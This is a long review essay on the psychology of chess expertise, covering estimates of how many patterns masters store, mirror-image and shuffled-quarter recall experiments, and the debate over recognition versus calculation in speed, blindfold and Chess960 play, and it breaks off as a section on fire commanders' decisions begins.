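The psychologist Dennis Holding thought 50,000 chunks was much too high. He proposed that a player could use the same chunk for a group of white pieces and the matching group of black ones, which would halve the number. If the chunk also applied wherever the group stood on the board, the number would fall further.

A castled white king often stands on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and a castled black king on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7. Either king can also castle on the other side and end up on b1 or b8 behind three similar pawns. A player who stores exact squares and colours needs four chunks for these positions, but a player who stores only the relations between the pieces needs one. If every pattern came in four such versions, 50,000 chunks would shrink to 12,500. The reduction could be larger for patterns that can turn up anywhere,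 since a group filling a two-by-two block of squares has 7 × 7 = 49 possible places on the board. But storing relations only removes versions that the player would otherwise have stored, and many patterns occur in just one place.

Holding's first step was a mistake. Gobet and Simon point out that MAPP already treated matching white and black patterns as one chunk, so the estimate of 50,000 had no such duplicates to remove.

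They also argue that moving a group of pieces changes its meaning. A white bishop on e3, protected by a pawn on d2, controls nine squares on an otherwise empty board. If the pair moves to h7 and g6, the bishop controls only one. A knight controls eight squares from c3 but only four from a3. If chunks didn't include location, a single chunk would cover groups with very different uses.

This is a reason for storing locations, but it doesn't prove that players do. A player could recognise the general pattern and then work out from the bishop's position which squares it controls. Gobet and Simon allow for something like this in a weaker version of their hypothesis, in which players have both kinds of pattern but recognise the specific ones faster because the general ones have variables that take time to fill. A recall test after a five-second look would then mostly show the specific patterns,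 even if the general ones mattered a lot in a game.

### Chess in the mirror

To test whether chunks record location, Gobet and Simon showed players mirror images of real positions. Reflecting a board from top to bottom swaps the two sides, so a white king on g1 becomes a black king on g8. Reflecting it from left to right moves the king from g1 to b1. Players saw boards with one reflection, both, or neither. Reflection preserves every attack and defence between pieces and, except in the rare cases where a king may still castle, doesn't change either player's chances. If chunks recorded only relations between pieces, reflection should not affect recall.

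Before testing people, Gobet and Simon ran the experiment on their simplified CHREST. It had learned from several thousand positions in grandmaster games, and every chunk in its net specified exact squares. They tested it on 50 new positions, each in all four versions. Then 25 players saw similar boards for five seconds each. Reflecting the boards top to bottom made no reliable difference to the players' results and only a small difference to the program's, so the table combines those boards with the unaltered ones.

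| | Unaltered or reflected top to bottom | Reflected left to right, or both ways | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masters (5) | 77.3% | 62.9% | 14.4 |
| Experts (11) | 49.7% | 38.6% | 11.1 |
| Class A players (9) | 34.5% | 27.5% | 7.0 |
| Program, average of 14 nets | 64.3% | 52.9% | 11.4 |

The players lost 10.3 points on average and the program lost 11.4. Each group of players recalled about a fifth less than it otherwise would have. When asked afterwards, none of the players had noticed how the boards had been altered.

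Left-to-right reflection probably hurts recall because it moves the kings. In a sample of 10,500 games, Gobet and Simon found White's king on the right side of the board after 20 moves in 82% of games, and on the left in 10%. Most reflected boards therefore put the king and its pawns somewhere players seldom see them.

The errors suggest that players failed to recognise groups, rather than recognising them and forgetting where they stood. Masters left out an average of 2.0 pieces and misplaced 3.9 on unaltered boards, compared with 6.0 and 4.7 on boards reflected from left to right. A player who knew a group only by how its pieces relate to each other would presumably remember it and sometimes put it in the wrong place, but most of the extra errors were missing pieces.

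These results are strong evidence against the idea that chunks record only relations, but weaker evidence against general patterns. Masters still recalled 62.9% of the pieces on the altered boards, about four-fifths of their usual score. The program, which had no general patterns, also kept about four-fifths of its score. Many small groups of pieces still look familiar when mirrored, so specific chunks are enough to explain the remaining recall, though they may not be the true explanation. Gobet and Simon say that masters surely have some general patterns, such as the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once.

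The program fits the average better than the details. Its loss grew until it had about 2,500 chunks and then levelled off. By the usual estimates, experts and masters both have far more chunks than that, so they should have lost the same amount. But masters lost 14.4 points and experts 11.1, though this could be chance because there were only five masters. Gobet and Simon also expected reflection to make the largest chunk on each board smaller, but the difference they found was slight and not statistically significant.

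Location-specific chunks alone do not guarantee that reflecting a position will impair recall either. Gobet's 1993 program still had the whole-board memory that templates later replaced, and reflection reliably reduced its recall only when it could not use this memory. The human results are therefore evidence both for chunks tied to location and against an additional memory that can store any piece on any square.

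Gobet and Simon conclude that 50,000 chunks is not excessive, because Holding's lower number relied on an assumption that turned out to be false. But refuting Holding's objection does not show that 50,000 is right, since the mirror experiment would have had much the same result whether masters had 20,000 location-specific chunks or 200,000.

### Swapped and mixed quarters

Gobet and Simon acknowledge that mirroring a position changes the direction of each relation as well as its place, so a pawn that protected a piece on its right now protects one on its left. This is a flaw because mirroring would also disrupt a chunk that recorded direction but not location. Gobet and Simon describe experiments in which the Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma altered positions in ways that avoided this problem.

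Saariluoma cut chess positions into four quarters and swapped two of them, for example the upper left with the lower right. The pieces within each quarter kept the same arrangement. His players, who ranged from modest club level to expert, recalled the unmoved quarters well, though not as well as in normal games. They recalled the moved quarters worse than random positions. When he moved all four quarters, they recalled the whole board only slightly better than random positions.

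Players may have avoided the moved quarters because they looked odd, with black pieces standing where white ones usually do. To rule this out, Saariluoma built boards from quarters of four different games, keeping each quarter in its original corner. The colours now looked normal, but the board as a whole did not come from any one game. Players recalled these boards about as well as real positions.

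| Board | Relations across the whole board | Location of the groups | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real game | Kept | Kept | Normal |
| Mirror image, left to right | Kept, but with directions reversed | Changed | About a fifth lower |
| Quarters from four games | Broken | Kept | Close to normal |
| All four quarters moved | Broken | Changed | Close to random |

In these experiments, recall depends heavily on location and surprisingly little on whether the overall position is coherent. The mixed boards are hard to reconcile with the idea that players remember a position chiefly by its plan or opening, because a board made of four unrelated quarters has neither. They are also a little hard for template theory to explain, since a large template should seldom fit such a board, though Gobet and Simon accept that good recall is possible without one.

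Moving a group has a much larger effect in Saariluoma's experiments than in the mirror experiment, presumably because the change is larger. Mirroring the board keeps pawns on the same row and moves the king to a side where it sometimes castles. Swapping opposite quarters can put a group of Black's pieces in the middle of White's camp, where that group almost never occurs. The effect is largest for groups moved to the least familiar places, as we would expect if familiarity is what matters.

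### Evidence for more general knowledge

Recall tests favor memory for exact locations, because a player scores nothing for a piece on the wrong square. Other tasks are more likely to reveal general knowledge.

In *Understanding Our Understanding of Strategic Scenarios*, Linhares and Brum (2007) gave players a set of positions and asked them to pair the ones that were alike. Strong players paired positions in which the pieces played the same roles, even when the boards looked very different. For example, two positions might be paired because one side's king is tied to defending a pawn in both, even if the pawn is on a different square in each. They concluded that chunks mainly encode the roles of pieces, not their squares.

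Bilalić and Gobet replied in *They Do What They Are Told to Do* (2009) that the instructions had asked for abstract similarity. When they repeated the experiment with different instructions, strong players changed their pairings. This seriously weakens a claim about what players see first or store most, but it does not weaken the more modest conclusion that strong players can recognise a shared strategic role on two boards with few pieces in common. A library of exact configurations would not by itself give them that ability unless many separate entries led to the same idea.

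Lane and Chang compared chess players' recall of positions with their scores on a test of chess knowledge. Knowledge predicted recall even after they controlled for how much the players had played and studied. If recall depended only on stored patterns, and those patterns only on exposure, knowledge should not have improved the prediction. Still, the finding is a correlation. People who learn more principles from a given number of games may also learn more patterns from them, and hours of study are a crude measure of what someone has seen.

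*Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) describes two earlier results that suggest the same thing. In one study, a questionnaire on verbal chess knowledge accounted for 48% of the differences in playing strength, although only three of the players were masters. In another, 15 multiple-choice questions accounted for 30%. Both figures concern playing strength rather than memory. They cannot show that the knowledge makes players strong, because strong players read more chess books.

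An experiment by Cooke and colleagues gives better evidence about memory, because the experimenters controlled when players received the general information. They described a position in words either before or after showing it, and the description improved recall only when it came first. If it just helped players guess missing pieces, it should also have helped when it came afterwards. It seems instead to affect how players take in the board, which is hard to explain with small groups of pieces alone. Template theory can explain this, since a description could bring the right template to mind before players see the position.

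There is also good evidence that chess knowledge is tied to familiar kinds of position. Bilalić and colleagues tested players who specialised in particular openings. The players recalled more and solved problems better on positions from their own openings than on positions from openings they did not play. Chassy and Gobet put the difference at one standard deviation of skill, or about 200 Elo points, enough to make a grandmaster perform like a master. Players who relied on a small set of principles that worked equally well in every position would not lose so much by switching to an unfamiliar opening.

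Specific patterns explain why masters recognise so much in a second, why they recall positions less well when the board is mirrored or its quarters are moved, and why specialists play worse outside their openings. They less easily explain how a player sees the same weakness on two dissimilar boards. General concepts explain that, and perhaps part of the link between knowledge and recall, but they don't obviously explain why a group of pieces becomes harder to remember when it moves to another corner.

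The two kinds of knowledge can also work together. Gobet and Simon observe that a specific cue can lead to a general response. Many different configurations might each suggest attacking the king or putting a piece on a weak square. In a condition-action rule of this kind, the condition is exact and the action is general. A player might have 50,000 exact conditions but only a few hundred ideas about what to do. Recall experiments test only the conditions, so a count of his chunks would not show how few ideas they lead to.

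### Counting the openings

The largest estimate of a master's chunks is 300,000. Gobet and Simon let CHREST learn that many for *Five Seconds or Sixty*, and Chassy and Gobet cite the number as an estimate of what top players need. At 8 seconds each, 300,000 chunks would take 667 hours to learn, still a small part of a master's training. The number is an exact count of the program's chunks, but it is an estimate for people only if they learn, recognise and recall as CHREST does. The program that needed 50,000 chunks and the one that used 300,000 also had different memory limits and different kinds of chunk, so the sixfold difference is not evidence that masters store 250,000 more patterns than the smaller estimate.

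To get a more direct count, Chassy and Gobet studied openings, the early moves that players learn from books and databases. Knowledge of an opening move is about as specific as knowledge can be, because it applies after one exact sequence of moves. They call such knowledge "monochrestic", from the Greek for "single use", in contrast to principles, tactical ideas and chunks, which a player can use in many games.

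They took 76,562 games from 2008, played by people rated between 1600 and 2399, and compared each with the tree of known openings in the chess program Fritz 12. They recorded which player first left the tree and how many moves had been played by then, counting each side's moves separately. They assumed that this player knew the opening up to that point. The average number of moves before the departure rose steadily with rating, from 14.3 for Class B players, the lowest-rated group, to 18.0 for masters.

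Depth is not yet a number of moves learned, because players must prepare for replies that never appear in a given game. Chassy and Gobet assumed that a player prepares one move of his own for each position and has to be ready for *n* different replies by the opponent. With White, he learns one first move, *n* replies to it, one answer to each reply, and so on. For masters, with *n* = 3 and a depth of 18, the sum is

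1 + 2 × (3 + 3² + … + 3⁸) + 3⁹ = 39,364

With Black, where the opponent moves first, the sum is 2 × (3 + 3² + … + 3⁹) = 59,046. The totals for White and Black add up to 98,410 moves, which is the source of the statement that masters memorise about 100,000 opening moves.

With *n* = 2, the same calculation gives 3,577. An earlier analysis of master games put the number of plausible replies at two, but Chassy and Gobet preferred three because computers have since shown that more moves are playable. That may be reasonable, but raising *n* from two to three multiplies the answer by 27, and they had no count of games to settle the choice. Real openings also branch a lot at first and later often allow only one good move, so no single value of *n* is right throughout.

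The measured depth may itself be a little too large, because a player who has forgotten the book, or never read it, can still find the recommended move by looking for a good one. A player who knows 16 moves has only to find one or two more this way to appear to know 17 or 18. By Chassy and Gobet's figures, an average position has 1.76 master-like moves, so a random choice among them would match a particular book move 57% of the time. They regard the effect as small, since the chance of matching 18 book moves in a row this way is about 4 in 100,000, but that calculation assumes the player guesses all 18. If masters really knew 17 moves instead of 18, the estimate would fall from 98,410 to 59,044, and at 16 moves to 32,800.

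Chassy and Gobet offer two comparisons to show that 100,000 is plausible. An earlier estimate, based on opening encyclopedias, was 24,000 moves. In the second comparison, two strong masters could distinguish positions in their own games from other positions with 97% and 89% accuracy. If they had memorised those games, each must have known at least 30,000 moves. However, recognising a position is much easier than reproducing all 80 moves of the game, and a few distinctive features could be enough to recognise it.

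| Figure | What researchers measured | What they had to assume |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 chunks | Recall by players and by MAPP | Masters remember as MAPP does, and its learning curve continues far beyond its own net |
| 300,000 chunks | Recall by players and by CHREST | People form and use chunks as CHREST does |
| 3,577 or 98,410 opening moves | How deep into known openings players got | Two or three replies to prepare for at each turn, the same depth everywhere, and no book moves found by good judgement |

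The similar totals don't confirm each other, because a chunk and an opening move are different things. The opening study also measured the difference in depth between weaker and stronger players across tens of thousands of real games. This difference is most easily explained if stronger players have memorised more exact sequences. That is direct evidence that part of a master's library is very specific, even though the library's size remains uncertain by a factor of nearly 30.

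### What a speaker stores

Counting entries also leaves out how much information each entry contains. In *Humans Store About 1.5 Megabytes of Information During Language Acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) instead estimated how many bits an English speaker must learn, where one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities. Their best guess for an adult was about 12.5 million bits, nearly all of it about what words mean. Syntax, the rules for combining words into sentences, accounted for fewer than a thousand bits.

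Vocabulary can be checked against real speakers, but the number of bits in a meaning depends on how finely people distinguish meanings and on how the space of possible meanings is modeled. The low figure for syntax counts only the bits needed to pick the right structures from a set of candidates that the researchers defined. A learner who also had to discover what kinds of structure are possible would need more. Even so, the gap between millions of bits and hundreds is so wide that it would remain even if the estimates were considerably off.

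For a rough comparison with chess, we can assume that each chunk contains four pieces. Each piece is one of 12 kinds, counting colour, and stands on one of 64 squares, which gives 768 possibilities, or about 9.6 bits. Four pieces take about 38 bits, so 50,000 chunks take about 1.9 million bits. The configurations would take fewer bits than this, because regularities in real positions allow a shorter description, but the moves and evaluations linked to each chunk would add to the total.

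Syntax is important even though it takes few bits to store, because a speaker uses it in every sentence, while most words go unused for days. If Mollica and Piantadosi are even roughly right, language combines a very large library with a compact procedure, and almost everything a speaker has to learn belongs to the library. Column multiplication has the same imbalance on a smaller scale.

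## Do strong players choose moves by recognition or by calculating ahead?

Psychologists have long disagreed about how much of a chess master's choice of move comes from recognising the position and how much from calculating what will happen next. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that strong players do both, but they disagree about which of the two separates a master from a weaker player.

*Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* breaks look-ahead into four steps. The player thinks of candidate moves, imagines each one with the opponent's replies and his own answers, judges the resulting positions, and picks a move based on those judgments. These steps work in any legal position, so they form a compact procedure. But they don't specify where the candidates come from or how the player judges the final positions, and a pattern library could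 supply both the candidates and the judgments.

### Recognition at every step

Chase and Simon proposed in 1973, roughly, that players calculate ahead by repeated recognition. When a familiar chunk suggests a move, the player makes it in the "mind's eye", an internal picture of the board. He then looks at the changed picture much as he would look at a real board, and recognises new chunks that suggest further moves.

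Suppose Black's king stands on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and a rook on d8 is the only other black piece near the back row. White has a queen on e2 and a rook behind it on e1, with nothing else on that column. A king shut in by its own pawns is a familiar pattern, and it suggests a check on e8. If White gives the check with the queen, Black's only legal reply is to take it with the rook. Giving up the queen looks absurd, but once White imagines the capture, he sees another familiar pattern, in which his own rook takes on e8 and gives mate.

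White has considered one sequence of three moves, counting each side's moves separately. If each side had 30 legal moves at every turn, there would be 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 such sequences to check.

Dennis Holding also thought that 50,000 chunks was too many. In his SEEK theory (search, evaluation and knowledge), players choose moves by searching and evaluating, general knowledge guides both, and chunks have no special role. He took the chunking theory to mean that grandmasters are stronger simply because their patterns suggest better moves in the position on the board, an explanation that would leave out everything after the first move.

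Gobet and Simon reply that Holding misread the theory, since Chase and Simon had said explicitly that recognition continues throughout the search. They also object that SEEK lacks a mechanism. For instance, to explain how masters play so well at high speed, Holding suggested that they quickly identify a goal and then search selectively around it. He did not say how they identify the goal so quickly or what makes the search selective, and recognition would explain both.

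Holding's more specific objections are only partly successful. He pointed out that most of the chunks Chase and Simon found consist of pawns, and that pawns suggest few moves. Gobet and Simon answer that players can tell from a pawn structure where the other pieces belong, such as a knight in front of an isolated pawn, and that players thinking aloud often mention pawn structures. This is a fair reply, but it makes the chunk a source of plans, and the player still has to do a good deal of work to get from the chunk to a move.

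In an experiment that is harder to dismiss, Holding and Reynolds showed random positions to players ranging from novices to experts. Stronger players recalled the positions no better after a few seconds, but they searched more effectively for the best move. So stronger players seem able to choose better moves even when they have no advantage in recognising the board. Gobet and Simon object that the recall test covered only the starting position, while players can also recognise patterns in the positions that come up during the search. That is true, but two or three moves into a random position, most of the pieces are still where they were randomly placed. The objection therefore holds only if small familiar patterns, such as a fork, are enough to guide the search on an otherwise unfamiliar board, which may well be true but isn't shown by the experiment.

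Gobet later built SEARCH, a model of how recognition and search fit together. According to *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*, templates let a player store information quickly, search among types of position as well as single moves, and make up for details that fade from the mind's eye.

SEARCH also shows why it is hard to predict how far ahead a master should look. Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* explains that a larger library has two opposite effects. It suggests moves automatically, so the player can follow a line further, but it also gives him reliable judgements of the positions he reaches, so he can stop sooner. In the simulations the first effect is stronger, and the average depth of search rises as a power function of skill. With 150,000 chunks, which Gobet takes to approximate a grandmaster, the model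 gets 62% of its moves from templates, 23% from chunks and 15% from general heuristics. These percentages describe the program, and as predictions about people they still need to be tested.

### Playing with less time

Masters recognise most of a position within a second or so, but calculating several lines of play takes much longer. Less thinking time should therefore hurt calculation more than recognition, so many researchers have used fast games to estimate how much each contributes.

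Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) used grandmasters' ratings to compare the quality of moves in speed chess and normal chess. Gobet considers the loss of quality they found in speed chess small, and counts it as evidence for recognition. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst later objected that the ratings did not distinguish masters from Class B players even in normal games. Class B players are far weaker than masters, so ratings that fail to show this difference could easily fail to show a loss of quality under time pressure too.

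In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), Gobet and Simon studied matches in which Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played national teams of four to eight opponents at once. Kasparov had little time to look ahead because he had to divide his time among the boards, but they concluded that he played only slightly below his usual strength. After adding four more matches, Gobet put Kasparov's median performance at 2682 Elo. Results varied a lot between matches, with the middle half covering a range of about 200 points.

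Whether the drop was slight depends on what one compares it with. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, put it at about 100 points, and remark that this would have moved Kasparov from first in the world to around tenth. The Elo system converts a rating difference *D* into the share of points that the stronger player should score:

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

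For *D* = 100 this gives 0.64, so Kasparov with plenty of time should score 64% against Kasparov with little. That is a serious handicap for a world champion, but even the hurried Kasparov was nearly 500 points above the threshold for a master. The matches suggest that he could lose much of his thinking time and still play better than almost anyone. They don't show that he had stopped calculating, since he still had some time for it.

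Bruce Burns (2004) studied many more players, in tournaments of blitz chess, where each player has five minutes for the whole game. That is 7.5 seconds a move, under 5% of the normal time, according to Innovations Report's *Chess masters are quick on the trigger*. Burns reasoned that if players differ mainly in fast processes such as recognition, the best players at normal speed should also be the best at blitz. They were, and blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in players' ratings in his samples (a correlation of 0.9). The link was weaker among lower-ranked players, as he had also predicted.

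Even a correlation this high could arise if players never recognised anything and differed only in how fast they calculate. A player who examines two positions a second sees twice as many as a player who examines one, in both blitz and slow games. The faster calculator would win more often at both speeds, so the ratings at the two speeds would agree closely. Burns's inference needs the further assumption that 7.5 seconds leaves hardly any time to calculate. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) disputes this assumption and reports that stronger players also calculate more accurately.

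Van Harreveld and colleagues studied how shorter time limits affect chess results, using games between players of various strengths on an online server and then world championship matches. In both, differences in skill predicted the result less well when the players had less time. The researchers conclude that slow processes matter at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. If masters owed their advantage to recognition, reducing their thinking time should have preserved most of that advantage or even increased it.

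This finding is compatible with Burns's, since ratings can predict blitz results very well and still predict slow games better. Accidents are another possible explanation for the finding. Players in fast games more often overlook a piece or run out of time in a winning position, and may then lose to somebody weaker. Such accidents make any kind of skill a poorer predictor of the result.

### One set of blunders, two readings

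Chabris and Hearst (2003) counted blunders to avoid relying on subjective ratings or game results. At the annual Monaco tournament, top grandmasters played each other once at rapid speed, with under 30 seconds a move, and once "blindfold", without seeing the pieces. Chabris and Hearst compared six years of these games with slow games between the same players, at about three minutes a move. They used a chess program to find blunders, which they generally defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice.

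The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games and 6.85 in rapid ones. The difference was statistically significant, and the pattern was the same when Chabris and Hearst counted only larger errors. They called the decline in quality of play substantial and took it as evidence that calculating ahead matters more than Chase and Simon or Gobet and Simon had thought.

Gobet thinks the same numbers support recognition. The players had less than a sixth of their usual time, yet they made only 36.5% more blunders, an increase of 0.18 percentage points as a share of all moves. He argues that if search were the key to chess skill, and the number of positions examined is proportional to thinking time, such a large cut should have caused more blunders. He also doubts the significance test because it treats moves as independent, although one blunder may lead to another. He adds that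 a few players could have made most of the errors.

Each side of the debate has chosen a valid comparison that favors its view. Rapid games at Monaco lasted about 49 moves per player, or 98 in all, so the increase comes to about one extra blunder in every five or six games. These extra blunders are a tiny fraction of the moves, but a mistake of 1.5 pawns is often enough to decide a game between grandmasters.

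Gobet's argument from the sixfold cut has a weakness, because extra calculation brings diminishing returns. Suppose a player considers *b* moves at every turn. To look *d* moves ahead he must examine roughly *N* = *b*^*d* positions, so

*d* = log(*N*) / log(*b*)

Dividing *N* by six reduces the depth by log(6)/log(*b*), where *b* is the number of moves considered at each turn. This is 1.6 moves if *b* is three and exactly one if *b* is six. A player who relied only on calculation would lose just a move or two of depth from a sixfold cut in time, and he might not blunder much more often. The recognition theory also predicts some decline, because a player with less time recognises fewer patterns in the positions he imagines. Without a figure from each theory for how large the decline should be, a loss of this size can't decide between them. Gobet makes much the same point about calling the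 loss substantial.

The number of blunders found also depends on the chess program used to check the games. In *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010) checked the same Monaco games with a stronger program, which found more blunders. They then added later tournaments.

| Monaco tournaments | Analysis | Rapid: blunders per 1,000 moves | Blindfold: blunders per 1,000 moves |
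|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–1998 | Chabris and Hearst | 6.85 | 7.63 |
| 1993–1998 | Jeremic and colleagues | 7.21 | 9.02 |
| 2002–2007 | Jeremic and colleagues | 5.84 | 8.42 |

Players made 1.37 fewer blunders per 1,000 moves in the later rapid games than in the earlier ones, a drop about three-quarters the size of the gap that Chabris and Hearst found between slow and rapid play. Jeremic and colleagues suggest that grandmasters had got used to playing faster, since the World Chess Federation shortened most tournament games from 2000 onwards. The later players also had higher ratings, though ratings in general had risen. If practice at speed explains even part of the improvement, the extra blunders in rapid games depend partly on training and are a poor measure of how much players rely on calculation.

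In the later tournaments, the grandmasters made 44% more blunders per move in blindfold games, so seeing the board evidently helps. Still, they made fewer than ten large errors per 1,000 moves while relying entirely on an imagined position. A mind's eye that accurate could certainly support recognition several moves ahead, as Chase and Simon's account requires. Critics of the comparison have noted that blindfold players may have chosen safer moves, which could make their visualisation look a little better than it was.

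Research covered in Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* found that time had practically no effect on error rates unless players had less than ten seconds for a move. The difficulty of the position mattered more than time or skill, which suggests that any average over a whole game mixes many easy decisions with a few hard ones. The finding about time fits poorly with the Monaco results, where grandmasters made more mistakes even with nearly 30 seconds a move.

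Comparing a player's first idea with his final choice in the same position avoids some of these problems. Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) did this in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, using a chess program to score each player's first and final moves. Experts and less skilled players both improved significantly by thinking longer, on easy problems as well as hard ones. So recognition gives an expert a good first move, but not his full strength. The problems were tactical and had a clear best move, which is where calculation ought to help most, and the benefit could be smaller in quiet positions.

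### How far ahead do strong players look?

De Groot's study from the 1940s seemed to show that chess masters don't calculate more than weaker players, which would mean that calculation isn't what separates them. He asked players to think aloud as they chose a move. According to *Expertise-dependent visuocognitive performance of chess players in mating tasks*, his 22 players ranged from six grandmasters down to ordinary club players, and players at all levels considered a similar number of moves. The best players reached the good moves earlier. De Groot remarked that Max Euwe, a former world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

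Later work has qualified this. Chassy and Gobet explain that most analyses of de Groot's data compared grandmasters with candidate masters, who are already about 600 Elo points above the average player. Studies that included weaker players consistently found that stronger ones searched more. But in some studies, grandmasters and international masters searched much less than ordinary masters.

Campitelli and Gobet suspected that earlier studies had found little effect of skill on search because of the positions used, so they chose very complicated ones. Skill now strongly affected both how deeply players searched and how many positions they considered, and the players searched far more than in earlier studies, sometimes ten times as much. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that experts rely mostly on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and calculate at length when the position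 requires it. This would explain why de Groot found so little difference, and why a grandmaster sometimes searches less than a master, because he may need less calculation to solve the same problem.

Counting the moves that players mention aloud is a rough measure of depth, since they may not say everything they consider. Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, avoided this problem by using a simpler game, in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a small board. To estimate how far each person planned, they fitted the players' moves with a model that searches ahead and judges positions by simple features. Planning depth grew with expertise, both in the laboratory and in a very large set of games played on mobile phones. Experts also remembered and rebuilt the boards more accurately.

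Gobet's model, SEARCH, also predicts that masters search deeper, so deeper search doesn't support Holding's view over Gobet's. In the model, masters look further ahead because they keep recognizing patterns that bring moves to mind. A study would have to separately vary what players know and how much they can calculate to find out which one drives the other.

A recent study of beginners illustrates the difficulty. Isidoro Astudillo-Sandoval and colleagues tested 51 university students with 6 to 24 months of basic chess training (*Cognitive foundations of chess performance in novice players*, described in Petrova (2026), *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players*). The researchers estimated each student's Elo rating from ten chess puzzles. They also gave the students general tests of visual working memory, mental flexibility, planning and mental rotation, and had them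 rebuild 20 real and 20 random positions after seeing each for five seconds.

Recall of real positions was the best predictor of the students' ratings and explained 35% of the differences between them. Planning and flexibility did not predict ratings. Working memory was related to ratings on its own, but not significantly once the researchers put all the measures in one statistical model.

The study suggests that the link between chess skill and memory for real positions starts within the first two years of training, long before a player could have stored anything like a master's library. Petrova describes the result as evidence that novices rely extensively on recognising patterns "rather than purely calculating moves ahead", but the experiment doesn't establish that, because nobody measured how the students calculated in a chess position. The closest test was a puzzle about moving discs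 between pegs, and somebody can be good at that without being able to follow a line of chess moves.

### When a familiar solution hides a better one

If stored patterns guide a player's search, they should sometimes mislead it. These mistakes are better evidence of how players choose moves than good moves are, because a player can find a good move by either recognition or calculation.

Saariluoma gave players positions with two ways to force mate, a longer, standard one and a shorter, unusual one. Gobet and Simon report that the players tended to choose the longer one. A player who only calculated, checking short sequences before long ones, would have found the shorter mate first. The players' choice suggests that recognition determined which sequence they looked at.

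In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) measured how much recognition can hurt a player's performance. They gave players problems with a familiar solution that worked and a less familiar one that was better. The familiar solution kept even experts from finding the better one, and it lowered their performance to about the level of players three standard deviations (some 600 Elo points) weaker. The effect was smaller in stronger players, so a larger library of patterns does not simply make people more rigid. The best players may have a better stock of alternatives, or they may be more willing to keep calculating after they find something that works, but these results don't show which.

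The Psychologist describes Nikolai Krogius's idea of "chess images". Krogius, who wrote on the psychology of chess, used the term for a player's overall picture of a position, including his judgment of it. When the opponent makes a surprising move, the player may keep thinking with the image from one move earlier and miss a new opportunity.

### Chess with shuffled pieces

Chess960 offers a much larger test. It has the same rules as ordinary chess, but the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 arrangements, chosen at random. Nobody can usefully memorise openings for all of them, so in principle players should have to think through their first move.

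Salant, Spenkuch and Almog (2025), in *The Memory Premium*, examined the first move that 147,357 players made in their first game of Chess960 on Lichess. All played White in rated games. They were experienced but mostly not strong, with an average rating of 1555 and a median of 276 earlier games of ordinary chess on the site. Salant and colleagues counted a move as "in memory" if the player had opened with it at least once in those games. The average player had 4.5 such moves. The researchers also used a strong chess program to rate every possible first move in each of the 960 starting positions.

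A raw comparison would mislead, because some opening moves are popular for good reasons, and popular moves are also the ones players are likely to have used before. Salant and colleagues therefore fitted the equation

*Choose* = *δ* × *InMemory* + *γ* × *Quality* + *μ* + *error*

*Choose* is 1 if the player picked the move and 0 if not, *InMemory* is 1 if he had used it before, *Quality* is the program's rating of the move, and *μ* is a separate constant for each opening move that accounts for its general popularity. *δ* measures how much having used a move before affects whether a player picks it, by comparing players who have used it with players who haven't when the move is equally good for both.

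Players chose a move 3.8 to 4.5 percentage points more often if it was in their memory, depending on what else the equation controlled for. There are about 20 possible first moves, so the average move had a 5% chance of being chosen. On these figures, previous use raises a typical move's chance from about 4% to about 8.5%. Players chose a very good move (95th percentile of quality) 3.2 points more often than a very bad one (5th percentile), a smaller difference than between a remembered move and an unfamiliar one.

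The preference for familiar moves behaves like memory. It was stronger for moves the player had used often or recently, and it increased with the number of pieces that happened to start on their usual squares. It was weaker in the second game of Chess960 if the first had started from a very unusual position, as if that game had interfered with memories of ordinary chess. Taste could also lead players to repeat moves, since someone who likes to start with a pawn at the side of the board may do so in both ordinary chess and Chess960 without recalling anything, but taste alone would not obviously produce all of these effects.

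Salant and colleagues also followed players over time. After a player used a new opening move in ordinary chess, his use of the same move in Chess960 rose by about 0.3 points. This is the best evidence that memory causes the choice. The increase is much smaller than the main effect, partly because the player had used the new move only once, whereas the remembered moves in the main comparison had been played over a hundred times on average.

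Experience reduced the reliance on memory but didn't remove it. Among players who went on to play at least 50 games of Chess960 as White, the preference fell quickly, then levelled off at about 2.5 points after about 25 games. It was about as large in players with above-average ratings (4.7 points) as in those with below-average ratings (4.4 points), although very few of the stronger group were masters.

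A first move is also where habit should have the most influence. No pieces are under attack yet, so there is little to calculate, and improving the move by one standard deviation raises White's chance of winning by only about one percentage point. A player who chooses a habitual first move loses little and saves effort. The same player might calculate carefully ten moves later, when a wrong move could lose a piece.

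Relying on memory was also reasonable for most of these players. On average, their remembered moves were better than the unfamiliar ones they chose, and a random choice from the moves they remembered would have been better than a random choice from all the legal moves. Remembered moves tended to be worse only in the starting positions that were least like ordinary chess.

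## Do firefighters, doctors and other professionals decide by recognition?

A fire commander often has less than a minute to decide where to send a crew, and a wrong choice can lead to deaths. In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues began asking commanders how they make these decisions. They guessed that commanders have time to compare only two options, which they thought was a radical idea. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports that commanders generally didn't compare even two.

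### Twenty-six commanders

The researchers interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each described at least one difficult or unusual incident, and most of the incidents had happened within the past year. After the officer told the whole story, the interviewers rebuilt the timeline with him and went through each *decision point*, a moment when he could have acted differently. They asked what he had known, what else he had considered and how he had chosen.

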